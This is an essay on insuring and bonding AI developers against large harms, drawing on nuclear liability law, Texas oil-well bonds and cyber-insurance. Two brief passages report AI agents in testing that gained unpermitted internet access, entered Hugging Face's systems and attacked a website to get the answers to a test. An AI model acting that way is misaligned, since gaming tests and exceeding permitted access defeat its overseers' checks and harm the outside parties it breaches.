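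Insurers also worry about going bankrupt. Kunreuther and colleagues describe firms that set a maximum tolerable chance of insolvency and price each new policy to stay below it. The working paper *Ambiguity and insurance robust capital requirements and premiums* models an insurer that considers a range of estimates of its chance of insolvency. Under fairly general conditions, the insurer needs at least as much capital for a more ambiguous set of policies as for a less ambiguous one. The ambiguity charge in the table works the same way.

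*Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) tested whether the kind of ambiguity affects the price insurers set. American insurers were asked to price cover for 1,000 homes that might each suffer $100,000 of damage from a flood, hurricane or fire. In one version, two risk-modelling firms both put the probability at 1%. In another, both firms gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, and in a third, one firm said 0.5% and the other 2%.

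On average, the insurers wanted 25% to 30% more for a one-year policy when the probability was ambiguous. When the firms contradicted each other, the insurers wanted 8.5% more for floods and 13.9% more for hurricanes than when the firms agreed on a range, but 8.3% less for fires.

Most or all of the 25% to 30% increase could come from averaging rather than a dislike of ambiguity. An insurer who averaged 0.5% and 2% would get 1.25%, and would charge 25% more than at 1%. Averaging is a harder way to explain the actuary's extra 25%, since the best estimate was 35% both times, or the higher price when the firms contradicted each other, since the average was the same in both versions. Experts on AI catastrophes also tend to contradict each other rather than agree on a range, so insurers might well charge more for that risk, as these insurers did for hurricanes.

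### Can an insurer make its customers safer?

Insurance can make a customer more careless, because somebody else will pay for the harm. Economists call this *moral hazard*. At the plant where $30 million a year of safety equipment prevents $50 million of expected harm, a company with $20 billion buys the equipment to avoid paying damages. But if the company could buy full insurance at a fixed price, it would have no financial reason to keep the equipment.

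The insurer could solve this by taking $50 million off the premium of any plant with the equipment. The discount would work even on a judgment-proof company with only $1 billion, as long as the law required it to insure against the full $10 billion of harm. But to offer the discount, the insurer has to know that the equipment halves the risk and check that the plant uses it.

An insurer can also leave its customer to pay the first part of any loss, make certain precautions a condition of cover, or refuse to sell. Insurers sometimes improve safety across a whole industry. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments still turn its model codes into law, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. Fathom, a non-profit that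 promotes private verifiers of AI systems, sponsored the report. Car insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory. Such work can be profitable because an insurer keeps the premium when an accident doesn't happen.

But a liability insurer pays for successful claims, and it can reduce those claims without reducing harm. If it could avoid $5 million of claims by spending either $4 million on safety or $1 million on lawyers, it would hire the lawyers. Trout writes that the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff found that cyber-insurers did something like this by paying for lawyers who kept damaging information about a breach hidden.

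Insurers can also discourage their customers from recording safety problems. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article, describes a suggestion by the venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI. He thinks the voluntary accord of September would have more force if insurers could sometimes deny executives personal liability cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. Executives would then have a stronger reason to fix problems, but also a reason to prefer that staff not report them.

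Trout argues that insurance reduces harm on balance only if policyholders would otherwise take much too little care, perhaps because they couldn't pay for the harm, are racing their competitors or are too optimistic. The insurer must also be able to see how careful they are, and must find preventing harm more profitable than fighting claims. He expects these conditions to hold mostly for large accidents that hurt outsiders, because a company that often injures its own customers will lose business anyway.

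He also expects more from an insurer that specialises in one industry and has a few large customers. Such an insurer can afford to employ experts, and if it has no competitors, it can pay to make its customers safer without then losing them to a rival.

Trout prefers to combine insurance with strict liability, partly because strict liability leaves lawyers less to argue about. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company by what similar companies do, so an insurer that covers a whole industry could save money by keeping the industry's standards low.

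### Nuclear plants, fuel tanks and computer networks

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurers that provides the liability cover that reactors must have, comes close to Trout's ideal. It has no competitors for that cover, employs nuclear engineers and inspects the plants. Plants that do badly pay a surcharge. According to Trout, the surcharges tend to be consistent with the NRC's reports and with a safety index that the nuclear industry mostly keeps private.

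The pool can therefore tell better plants from worse ones without waiting for meltdowns, but it is less clear that the pool makes plants safer. The NRC also inspects the plants and can shut one down, so the owners might have taken the same precautions without any insurer. The pool has also been cautious about how much it will pay, and its maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, is not much higher than in 1957.

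Underground fuel tanks are a better test, because some owners had private insurance and others didn't. Kunreuther and colleagues describe how the American government required petrol stations and other tank owners to show that they could pay for leaks. The country had about 1.5 million regulated tanks, and officials thought at least a quarter were leaking. Few insurers would cover the tanks, because they couldn't estimate the risk without regular inspections. Many states set up funds instead, paid for by fuel taxes and owners' fees. These funds charged roughly a tenth of what a commercial insurer would have, and an owner generally saved little by replacing an old tank.

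Haitao Yin, Alexander Pfaff and Howard Kunreuther argued in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011) that private insurance could do better than fines or safety rules, because small firms could escape a large fine by going bankrupt and agencies had too few inspectors to enforce the rules. In another paper that year, Yin, Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% after Michigan closed its state insurance fund and owners turned to private insurers, which charged more for tanks likely to leak.

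This is good evidence that insurers can change how people behave, but it doesn't show that they could do so without a loss record. Fuel tanks leaked often enough for insurers to learn which kinds were dangerous, and a leaking tank today is much like one that leaked ten years ago.

Cyber-insurance, which covers data theft and attacks on computer networks, is a closer parallel to AI and a less encouraging one. Schwarcz and Wolff concluded in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that cyber-insurance had mostly failed to make companies more secure. According to CSIS's summary of their findings, insurers competed by lowering prices and widening cover, demanded few precautions and enforced them unevenly. They also reimbursed customers for ransoms, which arguably helped fund more attacks.

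Trout replies that cyber-insurers have at least priced the overall risk well. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber-insurers' losses that year came to only 32% of their premiums. But much of the attacks' cost fell on other insurers. The drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion for NotPetya under ordinary property policies. A profitable insurer also may not have made anybody safer, only charged enough and excluded the largest losses.

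Insurers have done worst with dangers they hadn't thought about. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and Chicago's O'Hare airport then paid over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Life insurers came through the COVID-19 pandemic fairly well because they had planned for an epidemic, but business-interruption insurers hadn't planned for long lockdowns.

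Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have identified, even if its probability is uncertain. The dangers of AI are only partly identified. Insurers know that people worry about cyberattacks by AI agents, but few underwriters would have guessed in June that agents would attack a website to find the answers to a test they were taking.

### What AI companies can buy in late 2026

Insurers offer AI companies little cover compared with what those companies might owe. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, told the Wall Street Journal that it insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million. AIUC has the same limit, according to CSIS, and a third seller, Armilla, has a limit of $25 million. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic settled a copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion, five times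 that amount.

George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells AI insurance, says that the largest developers want billions of dollars of cover, which "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". According to the Hindustan Times article, insurers that specialise in AI say these developers could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions. Sellers benefit when customers believe that the danger is great and cover is scarce, so the larger figures call for some caution. But the reported size of OpenAI's policy supports Lewin-Smith's claim about the shortage.

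Most businesses that use AI rely on *silent cover*, ordinary policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude losses from AI. If a chatbot defames someone, a court may have to decide whether the insurer pays. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way. Aon sells advice on such gaps, but its figure is plausible because insurers wrote most of their standard policies before businesses used generative AI.

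Insurers are now preparing to remove some of this cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes the two main forms. One excludes claims for physical injuries and "advertising injury", such as defamation. The other excludes only advertising injury, so a business would still have cover if an AI system's mistake physically injured someone. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

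More than 60 insurers have applied to use AI exclusions, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. But an insurer with approval doesn't have to use the exclusion, and AIG has said it has no plans to. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to look for cover elsewhere. Marsh represents buyers, so it wants wide cover.

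CSIS fears that businesses will stop using AI if they can't insure it. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such fears are exaggerated, because existing policies pay some AI claims and a separate market will probably grow, as one did for cyber-insurance. They may well be right about ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot promising a refund that doesn't exist, because insurers will soon have thousands of those to study.

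Mistakes that affect many customers at once are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a $1 million limit and a 1% chance of a claim for the full amount. It expects 100 claims, or $100 million. If the customers' accidents are independent, it will almost never get more than 140 claims, so it needs only about $40 million of capital on top of the $100 million it collects for expected losses.

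Now suppose that every customer uses the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance of a flaw that causes all of them to have an accident. The expected loss is still $100 million, but in a bad year the insurer owes $10 billion and needs $9.9 billion of capital. If capital costs 8% a year, the cost of holding it rises from $320 to $79,200 a policy, although each customer is no more likely to make a claim than before.

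Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 claims. He too works for a broker, but the calculation supports his claim. Insurers usually spread such losses by buying reinsurance, which doesn't help much if the reinsurers' other customers depend on the same few models.

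### Should governments require developers to buy insurance?

A company that can't pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one, since its policy would mostly protect other people. Weil would therefore require developers to buy insurance. But if nobody sells as much cover as the law requires, the requirement amounts to a ban. Weil accepts this, because he thinks a developer that can't persuade an insurer to take on the risk shouldn't deploy the system. Trout disagrees, calling it a "pyrrhic victory" to halt AI development for lack of insurance.

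Insurers would also refuse to cover some safe models, which weakens Weil's position. American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of capital, which also has to back their policies on every home, car and factory they insure. They couldn't sell a $1 trillion policy even to a developer with a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe. If the law required that much cover, the government would learn nothing about a model from an insurer's refusal. It would learn more from a refusal to sell $100 million of cover, especially if the same insurer had sold that much to a rival developer.

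Trout compares two ways of designing a mandate.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | The few developers with the most capable models |
| Harms | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
| Required cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers may not exclude harms such as biological attacks or failures of critical infrastructure |
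| Permitted insurers | Any, including one that the developer owns | Only financially strong insurers, and none that belongs to a single developer |

He expects the broad mandate to achieve little. Insurers would compete for customers, sell small policies and wait to learn about the risk from claims. The largest developers would insure themselves through a *captive*, an insurance company owned by its only customer. A captive would have little reason to object to its owner's plans.

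The narrow mandate could give developers a much stronger incentive to take precautions. In the earlier table, a precaution that cut the probability of an accident from 1% to 0.1% would lower the premium on $100 million of cover by $2.5 million a year. If the capital charge grew in proportion to the cover, the same precaution would lower the premium on $2 billion of cover by $50 million a year. A developer would then gain by spending $30 million on the precaution, which the smaller discount wouldn't justify.

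The insurer would have to know that the precaution had reduced the risk that much, and no current test of AI models could show this. The insurer might instead charge by the number of users, as cyber-insurers often charge by a company's size and industry. Like a tax on computing power, this would give a developer a reason to do less but no reason to improve its safeguards. Trout thinks it would still help, because developers racing each other release their models too quickly and too widely.

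An insurer can also demand a precaution without knowing exactly how much it helps. For example, cyber-insurers often require customers to protect their accounts with more than a password. An AI insurer could have required OpenAI to stop any test in which agents reached the internet without permission. That condition would have applied by 26 May, more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

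Trout expects commercial insurers to stop offering such cover somewhere above $500 million, so a $2 billion mandate would require a new insurer. He would encourage developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own, as nuclear operators eventually did for some of their risks. If the developers failed to agree, the government could make existing insurers create a pool, probably at a higher price.

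Suppose five developers owned a mutual equally and one of them carelessly caused a $2 billion accident. Each would lose $400 million. The other four would lose $1.6 billion in total, so they would have a strong reason to inspect the careless one beforehand. But the careless developer would lose $400 million instead of $2 billion, so it would have less reason to take care. If the inspections failed, the mutual would have made an accident more likely.

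Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators have done with similar bodies. But most American nuclear operators were local monopolies when they began inspecting one another, so they had few customers to lose by letting another company's engineers into their plants. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and much of what an inspector would need to see is secret. The mutual could instead hire its own staff and forbid them to share what they learned, although the developers already employ most of the people qualified for the work.

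Even a $2 billion policy would cover only a small part of the harm from the worst accidents. The insurer would pay $2 billion whether an accident did $2 billion of harm or $1 trillion. It would therefore have a reason to make large accidents less likely, but it would gain nothing if a precaution, such as a faster way to shut down a model, reduced the harm from $1 trillion to $10 billion.

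## What can a bond secure?

Insurance can weaken a developer's reason to take care, whereas an assurance bond keeps the developer's own money at risk. Before starting work, a firm hands over money, or a guarantor's promise of money, and loses it if it doesn't do what it undertook to do. (A catastrophe bond, despite the similar name, is an investment whose buyers lose their capital if a disaster occurs.)

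American states require bonds from oil and gas companies. An old well can leak methane or contaminate groundwater until somebody plugs, or seals, it. Plugging earns the owner nothing, so a company that is running out of money may abandon the well instead. Suppose plugging costs $50,000. The state requires the company to post a bond for that amount before drilling. Once the well stops producing, the company plugs it, an inspector checks the work and the state returns the bond. If the company abandons the well, the state declares the bond forfeit and pays a contractor to plug it. The company can dispute the forfeiture in court.

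### Deposits, sureties and insurance

With a cash deposit, the state holds the $50,000 itself. With a *surety bond*, a guarantor promises to pay the state up to $50,000 if the company fails to plug the well. *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* (Costanza and Cornwell, 1992) puts the guarantor's usual fee at 1% to 5% of the bond, or $500 to $2,500 here. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) reports that companies with few assets typically choose surety bonds.

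A surety pays when its customer has neglected a duty, even if nobody has been hurt, whereas a liability insurer pays when its customer owes damages. The insurer doesn't ask for the money back, but the surety can normally recover it from the customer, so it chooses customers much as a bank chooses borrowers.

The difference shrinks when the customer is bankrupt, because the surety then bears the loss just as an insurer would. If the surety can see how carefully each company works, it can charge careless ones more. Boomhower explains that if it can't, companies take no more care than before, but the fee still discourages some from staying in the business.

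### A bond for the worst plausible harm

The cost of plugging a well is fairly predictable. In *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, Perrings (1989) considered a less predictable case and asked how large a bond should be when a firm wants to do something nobody has done before. He worried about surprises like thalidomide, since a firm has little reason to look for a harm it may never have to pay for.

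His bond has two parts. The first covers the familiar aspects of the activity, and the regulator bases it on the harm expected from past experience. The second covers the new aspects and is based on the *focus loss*, roughly the worst outcome that would not greatly surprise the regulator. If a meltdown at a nuclear plant would hardly surprise the regulator, the meltdown is the focus loss, whatever probability anyone gives it.

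Suppose a new chemical carries a familiar fire risk with an expected harm of $2 million, and might also poison a river, which would do $300 million of harm. If the regulator finds the poisoning believable, the bond is $302 million. If research then shows that the chemical breaks down before it can reach the river, the bond falls to $2 million.

*A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposes that firms pay directly for known damage and put the bond in an interest-bearing account. A firm would get its money back only by proving that the suspected harm had not happened or would not happen. Otherwise the money would pay for repairs and compensate victims. Costanza and Cornwell add that the firm could recover part of the bond as evidence of safety arrived, and that a court-like body should settle refund disputes.

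A bond is attractive because the firm pays for uncertainty and profits from reducing it. If tying up money costs 5% a year, the river portion of the bond costs the chemical company $15 million a year. A $20 million study that ruled out the poisoning would pay for itself in 16 months, and the regulator wouldn't have to design the study.

The regulator also doesn't need a probability, but it still has to decide which disasters are believable. It then treats a remote danger like a likely one. If the chance of poisoning the river were 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected harm would be $30,000 a year, and the company would be spending 500 times as much to hold the bond. Perrings accepts that his method is very cautious at first, but he thinks this is right for a society that dislikes risk, since a firm can lower its bond by doing the research.

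### The cost of tied-up money

A deposit earns interest, so its cost is smaller than its size suggests. Perrings, in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research*, calculates the annual cost as the bond multiplied by the difference between the market return and the interest the authority pays. If a firm could earn 9% elsewhere and the authority pays 4%, a $10 billion deposit costs

$10 billion × (0.09 − 0.04) = $500 million a year.

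Costanza and Cornwell expected the difference between the two rates to be minimal on average. That is reasonable for a company that would otherwise keep the money in government bonds, but not for one that is borrowing heavily to grow. Some of the $500 million is no loss to society, because the money in the account is still lent out, but the firm will base its decisions on its own costs.

In the earlier example of the plant, $30 million of safety equipment would save society a net $20 million a year. A bond for the full $10 billion of possible harm would cost the owner 25 times that saving. An owner with $1 billion, who has the weakest reason to buy the equipment, couldn't post the bond. An owner with $20 billion could, but would buy the equipment even without a bond, for fear of lawsuits.

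Costanza and Cornwell reply that a business that can't take financial responsibility for a danger shouldn't impose it on the public. They also suggest that small firms could post bonds jointly through associations. Their reply is convincing when the bond is close to the harm a firm is likely to do, as with an unplugged well. It is weaker when the bond is based on a remote worst case, because such a bond would also exclude small firms that are fairly safe.

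*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) draws on economists' studies of bonds that workers post with their employers and lose if they shirk. It names three limits to environmental bonds: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions. A liquidity constraint means that a firm can't raise the money for the bond, however safely it operates.

Moral hazard can affect whoever holds the money. An employer who keeps forfeited bonds gains by accusing a good worker of shirking. A regulator with a tight budget could find fault with a properly plugged well, or take years to send an inspector. A legislature could reduce the temptation by requiring forfeited money to go into a separate fund and letting an independent panel decide disputes.

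The law may also limit what a firm can forfeit. Courts in English-speaking countries often refuse to enforce a contract that makes one side pay far more than the other side lost, though a legislature can authorise larger penalties. A forfeiture can also be hard to justify, as in farm pollution, Shogren and colleagues' main example. When fertiliser from 50 farms runs into one river, nobody can easily say which farms should forfeit their bonds.

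### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best evidence on bonds comes from a Texas law of June 2001 that extended a bond requirement from some oil and gas producers to all of them. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law to study how companies behave when bankruptcy protects them less from cleanup costs.

Each company had to post its bond when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Companies couldn't change their renewal month, which depended on when they had first applied for a licence, perhaps decades earlier. Boomhower could therefore compare companies that already had bonds with similar companies that didn't need them yet.

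Four-fifths of these companies had annual revenue below about $1 million, and the smallest fifth had less than $27,000. The table, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, gives the share of companies producing before 1997 that left the industry. Each year runs from March to February.

| Companies by size | Left in the year before the rollout | Left during the rollout |
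|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| All companies | 9.2% | 14.9% |

Posting a bond reduced oil and gas production by about 5% among the smallest 80% of companies. Production by the largest companies didn't change. Boomhower found no measurable fall in production at licence renewals in the three years before the bond requirement was rolled out or the three years after, so the renewal itself was not the cause.

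Many small companies sold their wells instead of closing them. The smallest three-fifths of companies transferred 15.6% of their leases during the rollout, compared with 9% in a normal year. For their most productive leases, the share rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Most of the production that small companies gave up went to larger companies with better environmental records.

After the rule, the number of unplugged wells abandoned each month by companies leaving the industry fell from about 16 to about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by a third among the smallest 80% of companies, while the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports no meaningful change among large ones. Blowouts per active drilling rig, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrollably from a well, fell by 69%.

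The evidence is strongest for departures and production, because the renewal dates created something close to an experiment. For abandoned wells, violations and blowouts, Boomhower mainly compared Texas before and after the change. He also checked the results for abandoned wells and blowouts against neighbouring Louisiana. This reduced the estimated fall in blowouts to 51%, but hardly changed the estimated fall in the share of departing companies that abandoned wells. He also looked for other new Texas rules that might explain the improvement and found mostly procedural ones.

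The improvement came partly from companies becoming more careful and partly from the small drillers with the worst environmental records leaving the market. The requirement therefore worked partly like a licence that sureties could refuse. A surety can screen customers well when it knows their finances and can look up their past violations.

The bonds were modest. A company with ten wells or fewer could post a $25,000 bond, and one with 100 or more could post $250,000 to cover them all. That came to $12,500 a well for an owner of two, but at most $2,500 a well for an owner of 100 or more. The rule therefore put the most pressure on very small companies, which fits the pattern of departures.

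### How old wells reach weaker owners

A large company can avoid plugging an old well by selling it to a company that will never be able to pay for the work. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) examines how often hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas changed hands between 1992 and 2023, and what happened to them afterwards.

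About 8% of wells change operators in a typical year, according to the NBER research summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Companies sell low-value wells more often than valuable ones, and usually sell them to smaller companies. Five years after a transfer, wells that have stopped producing are 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar wells that were not sold. The difference is larger when the buyer is small.

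Some of these sales have an innocent explanation. A small company with low overheads may be able to make money from a well that a large one would close, and wells that go to small companies are more likely to keep producing. But this doesn't explain why wells that have already stopped producing are less likely to be plugged after a sale.

Small bonds make such sales more attractive. If the bond is $2,500 and plugging the well costs $50,000, a seller that is no longer liable after the sale can save up to $47,500 by selling to a company likely to go bankrupt. The buyer may pay something for the well because it doesn't expect to plug it. If the buyer had to post its own $50,000 bond before the sale, the two companies would gain nothing from the bankruptcy.

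Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. *Managing Environmental Liability* compared 13 states and found that 11 set bond requirements too low to cover the average cost of plugging an *orphan well*, one left without an owner able to plug it. According to NBER's summary, the United States has an estimated 2.1 million abandoned, unplugged wells, though some may not be orphans because they still have an owner who could pay. A federal study cited in the summary valued the harm from orphan wells' methane at $1 billion to $2.2 billion a year.

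The Texas rule did not end the problem in Texas. The Pulitzer Center (2021) describes a family ranch with two dozen wells. A small company founded in 2014 acquired the wells along with other leases covering more than 18,000 acres, and its owner left a mess that the family has had to live with. On Resources Radio's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, Armitage recommended requiring adequate financial assurance from the start of a well's life. A company can most easily afford a bond then, because the well still has years of revenue to come. If the state waits until the well is nearly dry, the owner may no longer have the money.

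### Which AI duties resemble plugging a well?

Plugging a well suits a bond because an inspector can check the work, an engineer can estimate its cost, and the duty ends when the work is done. If the company fails, the state can use the bond money to finish the job. Some duties of AI developers have several of these features.

| Duty | What an inspector could check | When the state could return the bond |
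|---|---|---|
| Report listed incidents on time | Whether the logs contain incidents that the developer didn't report | After a final audit of the logs |
| Keep the model's weights secure | Access controls, storage and the results of staged break-ins | After the developer deletes the weights or another bonded company takes them over |
| Offer the model only to approved customers for a year | Customer accounts and records of use | After an audit at the end of the year |

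The limit on customers is probably the easiest of these to secure. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $200 million by breaking it, and an auditor would notice 80% of the time. The bond would have to be more than $250 million for the expected forfeiture to exceed the gain. At a 5% capital charge, holding that much for the year would cost $12.5 million. A forfeited bond can pay for plugging a well, but it couldn't undo a release, particularly if the developer had published the weights. The bond would therefore work only by deterring the breach.

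A bond for reporting is cheaper but adds less. In the earlier example, a penalty of about $50 million was enough to make a developer report an incident, and a bond of that size would cost $2.5 million a year. A rich developer would have the same reason to report if the law allowed a $50 million fine, and it wouldn't need to tie up any money. The bond is more useful against a company that might be bankrupt before anyone discovers the incident.

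A developer that posts a bond for the security of its model weights should forfeit the money if it fails a security inspection or hides a theft, but not if a theft happens despite good security and it reports the theft promptly. If it lost $100 million whenever somebody stole its weights, it would have a strong reason to keep quiet about a theft.

The closest match to an abandoned well may be a model whose developer goes bankrupt. The weights could be the company's most valuable asset, and its creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder, who might guard them badly. Suppose keeping the weights secure cost $2 million a month, and an administrator needed six months to find a suitable buyer or delete them. A $12 million bond would cover those six months and cost the developer $600,000 a year. The new owner would have to post its own bond before receiving the weights, so that a model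 couldn't pass to a weaker company as wells do.

### Could a developer post a bond against catastrophe?

Kysar argued in *Ecologic* that bonds were particularly attractive for nanotechnology because both its risks and its benefits were so uncertain. The same could be said of frontier AI. With a bond, a developer would also know what it had to pay before it released a model. The difficulty is choosing the amount and deciding when to return it.

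If the worst believable outcome is a $1 trillion catastrophe, a bond for the full amount would cost $50 billion a year. No developer would pay that to release a model worth $5 billion to society, so the requirement would amount to a ban. Perrings's method removes the argument about probability, but the same experts would then argue about which outcomes are believable. An expert who finds human extinction absurd might choose a bad cyberattack and ask for a $10 billion bond, while one who finds extinction believable could not put a sensible dollar figure on the focus loss.

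The economist V. Kerry Smith proposed refundable bonds for large developments that could damage the environment. ASU News' *Bonding out* (2012) quotes him as saying that raising the money "should not be a challenge" if the risks are manageable. A bond of a few hundred million dollars is a fair test of a developer's claim that its model is safe, but a $1 trillion bond is not, because no developer could raise that much, however safe its model was.

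A $10 billion bond is more realistic for the largest developers, but it would cover only 1% of a $1 trillion loss. A developer with far more than $10 billion would already stand to lose that much in court, so the bond would mostly keep the money available until victims needed it. Davis (2015) makes a similar point about natural gas producers, which may no longer exist by the time anyone understands the harm they did.

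It is also hard to say what would entitle the developer to a refund. A year without a catastrophe would hardly help a panel choose between an expert who put the risk at 0.01% and one who put it at 5%. If the developer has published the model's weights, somebody could misuse a copy many years later. Perrings thought a bond of fixed value might be reasonable for a project that would end long before its effects appeared, since nobody could learn enough in time to revise the bond's value.

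A bond that is never refunded amounts to a flat annual charge, which gives a developer no reason to improve its safeguards. A legislature could keep the most useful part of Perrings's idea by tying refunds to research instead of proof of safety. For example, a developer might deposit $1 billion and get back a quarter of it each time independent evaluators finished one of four agreed studies, whatever they found. Each finished study would save the developer $12.5 million a year, so it would have a reason to give the evaluators quick access to its models and logs. The evaluators would have to choose the studies, because a developer would prefer easy ones. A regulator would still have to decide what to do if the results were bad.

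## Who pays when the loss exceeds firm and insurer?

A $2 billion insurance policy and a $10 billion bond would together cover 1.2% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Victims would bear most of the rest, unless taxpayers compensated them. Congress faced the same problem in the 1950s, when companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants or supply parts for them because one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability and set in advance who would pay. Congress has extended the act five times, most recently to the end of 2065.

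### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

The first layer is ordinary insurance. The owner of each nuclear site buys $500 million of liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium in 2025 at about $1.5 million a site, or 0.3% of the cover.

If a nuclear accident does more than $500 million of damage, the owners of all the large reactors in the United States share the excess, whoever caused it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each reactor's share can reach $158 million, or $165.9 million with a 5% surcharge. The scheme covers 95 reactors, so their shares can provide about $15.8 billion. With the first $500 million, the total is about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that.

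| Damage from an accident at one reactor | Paid by the site's insurance | Paid by all reactor owners | Left for Congress to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $71 million | $71 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | Nothing |
| $90 billion | $0.5 billion | $15.8 billion | $73.7 billion |

The owners don't pay into the second layer until an accident happens, and then they pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year. After the $10 billion accident they would owe $100 million per reactor, so the last of the money would arrive more than four years later.

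If losses exceed the act's cap, Congress would "thoroughly review" the accident and take whatever action was necessary, according to *Senate Report 109-99*. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes this third layer as the government's. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the act doesn't specify a source of funds, so victims would have to rely on a future vote in Congress.

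The Fukushima accident did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, and the Japanese government had to help pay for it. In the United States, the cap for an accident at three reactors on one site would be $47.8 billion, which is higher than for one reactor because every owner would contribute three times. If the damage matched Fukushima's, Congress would have to decide whether to cover the remaining $42 billion or more. European countries that follow the Paris Convention commit some public money in advance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives minimum layers of €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member countries jointly. The total is less than a tenth of the American cap.

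Insurers paid the $71 million in the table for claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, out of $140 million of available cover. Their staff were handing out money for living expenses by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. No American accident has reached the second layer, so the system has paid small claims promptly but has not been tested by a large disaster.

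### Why does liability fall on the operator alone?

Suppose a faulty valve causes a meltdown. Victims might want to sue the plant's operator, the valve's manufacturer and the engineers who chose it. Under Price-Anderson, the operator assumes all liability to the public, including for its suppliers' mistakes, an arrangement lawyers call *channelling*.

Channelling liability to one company lets insurers offer a larger policy. If insurers were willing to risk $500 million on one plant, and ten companies each needed cover for an accident there, they could sell each company only $50 million of cover. When only one company is liable, they can put the whole $500 million into one policy. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so an insurer that covers the plant doesn't also have to pay under a policy it sold to a supplier, such as a valve maker.

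Victims benefit too, because they don't have to work out whose mistake it was. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must also give up most of its legal defences. But the valve maker has less reason to avoid making a bad valve. The operator therefore has to check its suppliers' work, which it can do if it understands valves about as well as they do.

### What does the cap cost, and who takes less care?

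A liability cap subsidizes a reactor's owner even in years without an accident, because the owner doesn't pay for the risk above the cap. Suppose an accident would do $116.3 billion of damage, which is $100 billion more than the cap. If the probability of such an accident were 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, the subsidy would be worth $1 million a year for each reactor, and if it were 1 in 10,000, the subsidy would be worth $10 million.

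Published estimates of the subsidy vary even more. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes revised that estimate to about $2.3 million in 1998, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. Critics call the subsidy unjustified, while supporters reply that the act guarantees compensation at little cost to taxpayers. The cost has been low so far, but no large accident has happened, so that record is a poor guide to what one would cost taxpayers.

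A liability cap's effect on care depends on how much the company could otherwise have lost. At the earlier plant, where $30 million a year of safety equipment halves a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident, a company with $20 billion would buy the equipment without a cap. With a cap of $4 billion, the equipment would save the company only $20 million in expected damages, so the company wouldn't buy it. With a cap of $8 billion, the equipment would save $40 million, and the company would still buy it. Neither cap would affect a company with $1 billion, which wouldn't buy the equipment anyway.

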